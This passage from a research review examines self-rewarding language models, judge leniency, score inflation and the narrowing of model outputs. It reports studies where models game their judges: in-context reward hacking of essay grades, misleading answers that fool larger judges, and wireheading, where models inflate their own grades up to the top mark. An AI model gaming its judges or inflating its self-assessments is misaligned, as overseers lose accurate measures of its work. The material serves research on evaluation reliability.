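With plain self-rewarding, performance peaked after one round and then fell by more than 12 points. Successive models ranked only 39% and then 46% of pairs in the same order, less than the 50% expected by chance. With CREAM, they ranked 73% and then 92% in the same order.

A consistent judge can still be wrong, however, and CREAM helped the weaker Llama 2 much less than it helped Llama 3. Two rounds of CREAM raised Llama 2 from 49.4% to 50.5%, while an outside reward model, supplemented with the correct answers, raised it to 59.4%. For Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better than the outside reward model after two rounds.

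CREAM's first round doesn't fit the explanation well. C averaged only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reversed pairs than to the original ones, yet accuracy still rose. The low average may come from an exception in that round, when the earlier model's ranking used plain probabilities instead of changes in probability.

### Two judges inside one model

A self-rewarding model can judge answers in at least two ways. It can grade an answer in writing, or it can score the answer by how much training has raised the answer's probability. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in Mistral-7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The two methods disagreed about which answer was better on roughly half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

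Zhou and colleagues trained the two judges to agree. When one judge was more than 70% confident in a preference, they trained the other towards that preference. They then ran DPO only on pairs where both judges chose the same answer. They also averaged the written verdicts over four versions of the grading prompt and, in later rounds, penalised long answers.

Each of three rounds used 4,000 prompts. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2 with a statistical correction for answer length.

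| Source of preferences | Win rate before | Win rate after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written grades | 10.65% | 10.74% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Change in probability | 10.66% | 14.15% | 37.5% | 37.7% |
| Outside reward model | 10.18% | 15.91% | 37.2% | 35.1% |
| Both internal judges, trained to agree | 10.81% | 24.92% | 36.6% | 36.5% |

The text of the study gives the highest win rate as 24.96%. Whichever figure is right, the consistent judges more than doubled the win rate but didn't improve mathematics results. MMLU results also changed by no more than about 0.3 points under any method. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gentle training on prompts unrelated to those tests, so the flat results don't show that the answers failed to improve, though the evidence that they did improve comes from other language models.

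Correcting the win rate for answer length makes a large difference. In a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions, three rounds of plain self-rewarding raised the uncorrected win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, while answers grew 85% longer. The corrected rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. The Llama 2 win rates were not corrected for length, and Llama 2's answers more than doubled in length.

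### When good and bad answers become too similar

Even with accurate rankings, a preference pair teaches the model little if the two answers are nearly the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, explain this with the size of a DPO update, which is proportional to

β · (1 − σ(β(a − b))) · (g₁ − g₂)

As before, a and b measure how far training has raised the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers. The terms g₁ and g₂ are the directions in which changing the model's parameters makes each answer more likely. If the answers are similar, these directions are also similar and almost cancel.

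In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went through four rounds of plain self-rewarding, and an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. Both answers in each pair came from the same improving model, so its worst answers had improved along with its best.

Their remedy uses answers from models at different stages. For each of 5,000 prompts per round, the current model and the original one each write seven answers, and the current model grades all 14. The lowest-graded answer, often from the original model, becomes the worse half of a training pair. A temporary model trained on these pairs then writes seven more answers, and any that beats the current best answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Because each round trains two models, the researchers compared two rounds of this method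 with four rounds of the plain method.

The length-corrected win rate rose from 8.7% to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for plain self-rewarding. Most of the advantage came from the fixed original model. Using it without the temporary model gave 25.7% after four rounds.

This study found small gains on tests with known answers. GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with plain self-rewarding and to 56.3% with the new method. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the results correspond to 36 solved at the start, 39 with the plain method and 43 with the new one.

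The advantage was almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and about three points for the 70-billion-parameter one, whose win rates were 35.6% and 38.7% under the two methods. Both methods did better when a separate, better judge with 13 billion parameters replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's own grading.

A fading training signal can explain why self-rewarding levels off, but not why Llama 3 lost 12 points in the CREAM experiment. A model that receives almost no updates should stay about where it is, so the decline must come from updates in the wrong direction, which wrong rankings can cause. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that self-improvement without new information typically levels off after two or three rounds, whatever the model's capacity. It links the two problems by suggesting that variety may fall because the model settles on wrong answers to some questions.

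### What does the theoretical guarantee cover?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. In their version, an answer's score is log pₜ(x), the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so the highest-scoring answer to a prompt is the most probable one.

The theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

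1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives its favourite answer, so a model that always gives its favourite a probability of 1% has a κ of 100. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its favourite answer to any prompt, and γ measures the favourite's smallest lead over the runner-up.

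The term with κ shrinks exponentially with each round, and Fu and colleagues give this as the reason self-rewarding works. They also prove that a single round can fail often when κ is large compared with n.

Extra rounds can never reduce the bracket by more than half, because c includes the starting model and 1/√c is therefore always at least as large as √κ. For the model that starts at 1% on every prompt, with c equal to 0.01 and 10,000 pairs per round, the bracket is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Using four times as many pairs would halve the factor in front of the bracket.

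More importantly, the theorem is about the model's confidence in its answers, not whether they are correct. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 40%. If the penalty for moving away from the current model has a weight of 1, each ideal update squares these probabilities and rescales them. "Sydney" rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This would count as success under the theorem, although the model has become more confident in a wrong answer. A majority-vote reward might have a similar effect.

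The guarantee also does not carry over directly to the experiments. A rubric grade comes from a judgement the model writes about an answer, and a probable answer may not earn a good grade. CREAM's score measures a change in probability, not the probability itself. The theorem also assumes a form of DPO that fits the exact differences between scores, whereas the experiments use only which answer scored higher.

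### Newer models and longer runs

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-rewarding on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote four answers to a school mathematics problem and accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. In the main experiments, the models had to answer without reasoning first, which kept their accuracy low.

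After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%. Its accuracy was 20.2%, compared with 20.9% at the start. Over five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy showed no clear change.

The possible gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many answers are wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers it accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

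acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

If a model's accuracy is a, its own scores can exceed that accuracy by at most 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. A stronger model therefore has less room for this kind of inflation on the same problems, but may have as much on problems that are hard for it.

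The flat accuracy is weaker evidence that self-rewarding can't improve a model, because each round used only 128 questions and even training on the correct verdicts raised accuracy by just three points. Chance also affected the result. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma 3 12B, acceptance rose without a gain in accuracy in three runs but not in the other two.

Zhou then made the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer and accept only answers that matched its own. This prevented the inflation, but accuracy still barely changed.

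The longest self-graded runs in these studies, in the CREAM and Qwen3 experiments, lasted five rounds. *ALMA* ran for nine, but with a judge that stayed the same. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and the experiments with 70-billion-parameter models stopped after two and four self-graded rounds, so how a larger model would do over ten rounds remains an open question.

Some newer methods do not train in separate rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the current model grades its own answers at every training step, so the judge changes continuously. However, it grades against criteria supplied with each task. *EvoRubric* (2026) trains one model to write both the answers and the criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model screens the criteria, and a frozen grader assigns the scores.

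## Why can scores rise when quality does not?

Several self-rewarding models gave themselves higher scores without becoming more accurate. This kind of score inflation has three main causes: the judge becomes more lenient, the model learns to produce features that the judge overrates, and the model controls its own grade.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

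score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of a judge's score that doesn't reflect quality, such as extra credit for length, flattery or an answer's praise of itself. Scores inflate when average bias grows and average quality doesn't. This happens when the judge becomes more lenient and scores the same answers higher. It also happens with an unchanged judge if the model writes more of the kinds of answers that the judge overrates. A model that is rewarded according to the grade it gives itself can set that grade directly, so the score need not depend on quality. Scoring old answers with the new judge, and new answers with the old judge, helps separate leniency from changes in the answers.

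### A judge that becomes more lenient

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had one model, Llama 3 8B, write answers, grade them out of five, and compare pairs of its own written judgements to pick the more accurate one.

In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. The researchers used the average grades to select two answers for each preference pair. The judge tended to favour long answers, so from the second round the researchers treated answers near the top of a prompt's range of grades as equally good and chose the shortest as the preferred answer.

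To train the judge, the researchers took, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 grades varied most. The model compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the researchers used the results to rank the judgements with Elo scores, as is done for chess players. The best and worst judgements formed a second kind of preference pair. The researchers used DPO to train the model on both kinds of pair in rounds 1 and 2, and only on pairs of answers in rounds 3 and 4.

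When the model compared two judgements that gave different grades, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in round 1 and 97.7% in round 2. Training on such pairs makes the model more likely to give high grades, regardless of the answer's quality. When the grades were equal, the model preferred the judgement shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. No training pairs taught the model how to compare judgements, so these biases were probably a side effect of training the same weights to write answers and grade them.

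The researchers then had the successive judges grade answers from the original Llama 3. The average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of training. The model that wrote these answers had not changed, so the grades rose because the judges became more lenient, not because the answers improved.

Yet GPT-4 did judge the trained model's own answers to be better. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. About 2.5 points of that gain came from the initial training on grading examples, before the loop began.

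Both results can be true because the training used the order of the scores within each prompt, not their level. In the earlier example, a judge gave four answers 4.67, 4.00, 3.33 and 2.00. If a more lenient judge added 0.3 to each score, the same two answers would still form the preference pair. The length rule would also give the same result, because it measures closeness relative to the gap between the top and bottom scores.

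Leniency becomes a problem when grades reach the top of the scale. Suppose a judge gives an answer either a 5 or a 4 each time it grades it. If the chance of a 5 is 70%, all 11 grades will be 5 only 2% of the time. At 90%, this happens 31% of the time, and at 98%, 80% of the time. If all seven answers to a prompt had a 98% chance of a 5 at each grading, they would tie at 5 for about one prompt in five, and the model could learn nothing from those scores.

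Wu and colleagues found that ties were common and that higher grades made the judge worse at telling answers apart. The judge partly offset this by giving grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was told to use whole numbers. Better answers can also bring scores closer together, as in the temporal self-rewarding experiment by Wang and colleagues.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures ties in two ways: as the average share of answer pairs within a group that have equal scores, and as the share of groups in which every score is equal. In a group with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4, three of the six pairs tie, but the model can still learn from the group because one score differs.

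Leniency does harm sooner when training depends on absolute scores. For instance, a filter that keeps every answer scoring at least 4.5 would start accepting answers it used to reject.

Training the judge raised its agreement with human rankings only temporarily, from 63.2% before the loop to 66.6% after two rounds, and agreement fell back to 63.0% after four. Without judge training, the loop reached a win rate of 35.5%, four points lower than with it. But in a test where each judge picked the best and worst of the original Llama 3's answers, the two final judges agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often (64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without). Better ranking therefore doesn't clearly explain the higher win rate.

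### When the judge sees the earlier drafts

A judge's standards can shift even if its weights don't. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to edit 23 college application essays. One copy of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies repeated this five times. Three people also graded each version by the same criteria, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series.

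GPT-3.5's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell for the final version. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. It is reward hacking because the rewriting raises the score without serving its purpose, and in-context because it involves no training. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where human and model grades both kept rising. For depth, detail and style, human grades stopped rising after one rewrite or later fell. The gap between model and human grades was smaller with GPT-4, and people gave its later versions higher grades.

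Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge misread the criteria in the same way because they are the same model, so the edits would lead towards essays that both overrate. But another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or advice, and its grades stayed close to the human ones. If the essays just contained features that GPT-3.5 overrates, this copy should have overrated them too. The conversation must have influenced the judge that saw it, perhaps because that judge could see that the writer had followed its advice. That would be closer to leniency than to consistently overrating certain features.

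Inflation in the judge's grades depended more on whether the writer and the judge shared the same conversation history than on how long that history was. Inflation appeared when both had one earlier round in context, and it was worse when both had three. When one had three rounds and the other had one, the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades was no longer statistically significant. The same model was always both writer and judge, so the experiment can't show whether a different model would have been a better judge.

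### Features that the judge overrates

A frozen judge that scores each answer separately can't become more lenient, so any inflation must come from changes in the answers. In the earlier example with three types of answer, the mix changed because selection gradually favoured the polished but weaker type.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with frozen judges. Each judge received a problem and a worked solution, but not the correct answer, and its confidence in the solution became the reward. For each judge, Wang set a threshold at which it initially accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, started with 33% accuracy on new problems.

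| Frozen judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |

Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely in how many they accepted. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge, and none raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage of training.

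One example of the wrong answers the judges overrated comes from a problem in which Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then gained about five points on new problems, so the judges' scores had probably limited its improvement. The smallest model made no clear gain even with correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may have had another cause. But it ended at 32% in that control, which suggests that the weak judges caused the falls to 2% and 9%.

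Zhou found a similar pattern in self-rewarding. The original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, kept unchanged as a judge, accepted 65% of the wrong answers produced before training and 89% of those produced afterwards. Because the judge stayed the same, the answers must have become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average after training, which rules out a simple preference for length. Judges not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, with the rate rising from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 48% to 57% for a Llama model.

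Even a much larger outside judge can miss this kind of inflation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, then used them to train other models. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while gpt-oss-120b's began to fall. When the judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but the trained models got them by writing misleading answers. Such answers also got high scores from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. This is a reason for caution about Meta-Rewarding's win rate, because GPT-4, not people, graded that test.

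A judge can also overrate something as simple as speed. In the earlier example from *The Self-Improvement Problem*, each update made one answer fast enough for the judge to count and another answer wrong. For a program with 2k inputs, the general result after i updates is

measured score = i

true score = 2k − i

For up to k updates, each update raises the measured score and lowers the true score. The judge applies the same rule throughout and makes no random errors, so neither growing leniency nor noise causes the rise.

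The paper recommends keeping the short time limit for routine updates and occasionally using a longer one to expose such a decline. But a program that waited even longer before giving its correct answers could cause the same problem under the new limit. The proof shows that a harmful sequence of updates can pass the judge, but not that training is likely to produce one.

### Does retraining the judge help?

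If a model has learned to exploit its judge, the developer can train a new judge on the model's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation means raising a judge's score so far that true quality levels off or falls.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model marked the better answer in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels and then judged the language model's answers during training.

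With one round of labels, the large model's score eventually fell below zero as the language model moved further from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. The gap between the two judges' scores narrowed from round to round, though the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. Retraining helps because the new judge is trained on the kinds of answers its predecessor overrated, with labels that rate them lower.

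Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and it gave the best results overall. When the judges had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of successive judges was not clearly better than using the latest judge alone, but with 160 million parameters it did almost as well as training on all the labels.

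The results also depended on which model each round of training started from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, although it discarded any real progress from the previous round. When training continued from the latest model instead, the model overoptimised again in round 2, and its average true score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Training with a better judge did not undo what the model had learned from a worse one. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety, which left the model with fewer alternatives to learn from. Blending the latest model with its starting point allowed steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover.

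The labels in this experiment always came from the same outside model. If each judge learned from its predecessor's labels, the loop would have no such fixed reference.

### When the model writes its own grade

In ordinary self-rewarding, a high grade makes an answer more likely, but DPO doesn't directly train the model to give high grades. Meta-Rewarding comes closer because it also trains the model on its own judgements. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models* (Africa and Ting, 2026) removed the remaining separation by using the model's own grade as its reward. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is for.

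They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model writes | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An outside measure |
| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | The same outside measure |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's grade |

The model writes the same things in the last two conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of turning the grade into a reward. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

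Africa and Ting also prove that the top grade is always the best choice in the Selfgrade condition. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and suppose that an honest grade averages at most r, which is less than 1. Let γ be the weight of the next round's reward relative to the current one. A model that always gives itself the top grade collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If it grades honestly once and then does as well as possible, it collects at most

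r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, which is always positive. If a model's answers deserve a score of 0.2, one honest grade therefore means a loss of at least 0.8, whatever weight the future gets.

Llama's results on the summarization task matched the proof's prediction. Its reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while the measured accuracy of its summaries stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

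The accuracy figures come from ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low ROUGE score, so a grade of 0.7 might be fair for a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.2. Africa and Ting attribute the gap of about 0.55 between grades and accuracy in the Honest condition to overconfidence, but this mismatch could explain part of it. Under Selfgrade, the gap was about 0.92. The mismatch is present in both conditions, so the increase of about 0.37 is better evidence that the reward inflated the grades. The lower accuracy under Selfgrade than under Control is also meaningful, because ROUGE measured both.

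Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because the reward for honest work on them is less certain. Under Honest, grades on the reviews and the arithmetic were close to or below accuracy.

The proof concerns the grade and doesn't predict bad answers. A good answer and nonsense get the same reward if both have the top grade, so the reward gives the model no reason to write well or badly. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right under Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Llama's poor summaries may have been a side effect of the training method, which reinforced the answer along with the grade, so giving a bad summary a high grade could make that summary more likely.

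Separating the grade from the reward removed these two models' direct incentive to inflate the grade. Africa and Ting warn that this might not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence decisions about their release or future training. They did not test this.

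## Why do the outputs become more alike?

Selection can narrow a model's output even when the judge's scores are accurate. A single model's outputs can become more alike without different models becoming more like each other, and the reverse can also happen, so researchers need a measure for each.

A common method for measuring variety turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity between embeddings. This similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts, so higher similarity means less variety. Within-model similarity is the average over pairs of answers that one model gives to the same prompt, and between-model similarity is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt from two different models.

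### What a shared judge can do

Suppose two developers each use the judge described earlier to train a model. The judge gives a "high" label to 80% of explanations that open with an example and 20% of those that open with a definition. Each model trains only on its own "high" answers. At the start, 40% of model 1's explanations and 80% of model 2's open with an example.

| Generation | Model 1 opens with an example | Model 2 opens with an example | Chance that two answers from model 1 differ | Chance that one answer from each model differ |
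|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 48% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 91% | 98% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | over 99% | 4% | 3% |

The models converge even though neither is trained on the other's output. If the second developer's judge preferred definitions just as strongly, only 6% of model 2's explanations would open with an example by generation 3. Two answers, one from each model, would then open differently 92% of the time, although each model's own answers would vary little.

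Two judges can also share a preference because they were built on the same model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. If many developers built judges from the same open model, their systems might all drift towards its style. This is an inference, because the finding covers how reward models rank answers, not how that preference affects the models they train.

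Outputs can also become more alike when models train on each other's selected output, for example because it has spread across the web. Each model then trains on examples that other models' judges rewarded, as well as those its own judge rewarded.

### A network of models that share data

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, studied this exchange without a judge. In their theory, each model is a node in a network, and a link carries one model's output into another's training data. Model i gives its own real data a weight of 1 and synthetic data a weight of λᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the share of that synthetic data that comes from model j.

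In the simplest example, a single number describes each of two models. Training only on real data would put one model at 1 and the other at −1. If each model instead gives equal weight to its real data and the other model's latest output, the first moves from 1 to 0, then to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and eventually settles at 1/3, while the second settles at −1/3. The models remain different, but the gap between them is a third of what it would be if they trained separately.

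For larger networks, Wei and colleagues measure diversity as the variance of the models' average outputs. If links are equally strong in both directions, all models use the same λ and each model reproduces the average of its training mixture, then

output diversity ≤ real-data diversity / (1 + λμ₂)²

where μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. In the two-model example, λ is 1 and μ₂ is 2, so diversity falls to a ninth. If every model draws its synthetic data equally from all the models, μ₂ is 1. Diversity then falls to a quarter when half the training data are synthetic, and to a hundredth when 90% are. Two groups of models with few links between them have a small μ₂, so the groups can stay further apart.

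This measure covers only differences between models. A model that always produces 0 would count as identical to one that produces 1 and −1 equally often.

Stability is a separate matter, because a network can settle down with all its models nearly alike. Let βᵢ be a bound on how strongly retraining model i magnifies a small change in the synthetic data it receives, and let D be the matrix with entries βᵢwᵢⱼ. If the models start close enough to a balance point, and some conditions on their training hold, they return to it when

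ρ(D) < 1

where ρ, the spectral radius, is the long-run factor by which D multiplies a disturbance in each round. If two models train only on each other's synthetic data and have β values of 1.5 and 0.5, ρ is the square root of 0.75, or 0.87. The disturbance dies out, even though one of the models magnifies it.

Links can therefore steady a network while making its models more alike. In a small test with exact equations, Wei and colleagues made one of four nodes more sensitive than the others. A disturbance eventually shrank by about 40% per round when the nodes were linked, compared with 10% when each node used only its own output.

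They also trained real generators. In one set of experiments, they gave four small models different clusters from the 8-Gaussian data, which consists of points in eight clusters around a circle. More synthetic data generally made the models more alike, and this happened fastest in densely linked networks. Isolated models sometimes moved further apart, but only because each was collapsing in its own way, so a rise in measured diversity can be a sign of damage.

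The CIFAR-10 experiments used four image generators. One had real photographs of all ten classes, while the others had two or three classes each, such as cats and deer. The models again grew more alike as the synthetic share rose, and did so faster when the links were stronger. The evidence on network density is less clear, because the main text describes one network as sparser than two others, but an appendix describes it as fully connected. These image results come from single runs.

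The models in this theory exchange data, not scores. Without a judge, mixing pulls them towards the middle of their real data. A shared judge would also pull both models towards the outputs it scores highly. In the two-model example, suppose selection raised the average of every exchanged batch by 0.5. The models would then settle at 0.83 and 0.17 instead of 0.33 and −0.33. The gap between them would stay the same, because each model's own real data would still keep them apart.

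### How alike are language models now?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

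These figures need a baseline, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format. As a reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this baseline.

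The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from the original project and found that 90% used a river and 3% used weaving, with the rest spread over many other images. They also pointed out that "time is a river" is a very old human metaphor, so models might be reproducing a human habit. Neither study had human answers for comparison.

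In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words, such as the name of a tree, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older survey. Across 20 categories, the most common answer's share averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, but a broader group would probably have varied more.

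### Is the judge responsible?

Judges could cause some of this convergence if they score equally good answers differently because of style, since repeated selection would then favour one style. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and prompted judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when people had rated the answers similarly or disagreed about them. Part of that drop is expected, since a correlation usually weakens when there is less variation to explain. The result also doesn't show that judges prefer typical answers.

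Evidence from different stages of training suggests that judges aren't the main cause of the similarity seen today. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested four models from two open families after supervised training on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. The answers were already very similar after the supervised stage, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

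Parikh found the same pattern. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time before any of these stages, 54% after supervised training, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Some of the first increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Parikh compared the probabilities that the "base" versions of the open models, which had only been through pretraining, gave to about six popular answers in each category. The most common answer was already the most probable of these in 56% to 68% of categories.

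Supervised training seems to strengthen a model's existing favourites more easily than it adds new ones. Fortier and colleagues trained a base model on one example of its favourite metaphor for each of five topics, and those metaphors then made up 48% to 92% of its answers. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn it. If this holds in a closed loop, a judge that occasionally approves an unusual answer won't do much to preserve such answers.

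These studies don't completely rule out judges as a cause. Developers may use a judge to filter the examples for supervised training, as Kimi K2's did, so its preferences can influence the model before DPO. The reinforcement learning stage that Fortier and colleagues tested based rewards on checkable answers rather than a judge's scores. We also can't infer much about the effect of ten rounds of DPO from one.

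Parikh found no clear overall trend toward more common answers in newer releases after separating small models from large ones, although such a trend would be expected if shared data and judges were steadily making models converge. Newer models in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families did give more common answers, but several recent Claude models gave less common ones. Later training can also make a model's answers less common. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 came from the same base model, but v3.2's answers were about a third as likely among other models' answers.

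### A loop that needs no retraining

A model's answers can become more alike when it reads its own writing, even if its weights never change. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and uses them to answer questions. They started with real web pages and had a model answer each question ten times. The model then expanded some of its answers into articles, which became sources for the next round.

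For questions about topics like restaurants or video games, the researchers counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same items. For more general questions, the two answers in every pair they checked had to paraphrase each other. By these definitions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. That figure includes questions whose answers already agreed at the start, between 2% and 32% of them depending on the experiment. Collapse did not occur without the model's own articles.

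In one version, the researchers replaced a single source per round. After one replacement, 23% of the questions about named items had collapsed, up from 3%. When they replaced every source at once, 29% collapsed. In the most realistic version, the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search, and 74% to 83% of simulations still collapsed.

GPT-5.2 Chat's choice of sources acted as a form of selection, although no judge scored them. The model cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. Some of its articles were more direct and better organised, but among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% and 13.3%. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model favoured its own style or content it already agreed with.

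This experiment shows one model's outputs narrowing, but it doesn't show different models becoming more alike. When the researchers ran one question about popular streamers nine times, different names remained each time, much as unscored training loops can drift in different directions. Two companies' systems might therefore settle on different lists, unless each draws on the other's articles. The simulations also left out new human writing, which could slow the collapse. Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, whose products include a prompt-tracking tool, so the company has a commercial interest in how AI systems choose sources.

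### When is less variety a good thing?

If a question has one right answer, a good model should give it every time. Druck and Smith left out factual questions for this reason, and note that similar answers can also reflect real agreement among sources. Variety is most useful among answers that are all acceptable, and selection can help produce that kind of variety. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues in which models trained on preferences could produce more diverse answers than models without that training, once quality was taken into account.

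A developer can also reward variety directly, for example by dividing each answer's selection weight by the share of answers of the same type. In the earlier example, the judge labelled sound, polished and poor answers "high" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Ordinary selection multiplies each type's share by its probability. Dividing by the share leaves only the probability, so every later generation contains 37.5% sound, 50% polished and 12.5% poor answers.

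Rewarding variety would keep true quality at 0.60, below the 0.70 that ordinary selection reached after three generations but above the 0.50 it then fell towards. It would also keep the sound answers available for a better judge, along with poor answers that ordinary selection would have removed. In practice, the developer would need a reliable way to tell answers with different ideas from answers that differ only in wording.

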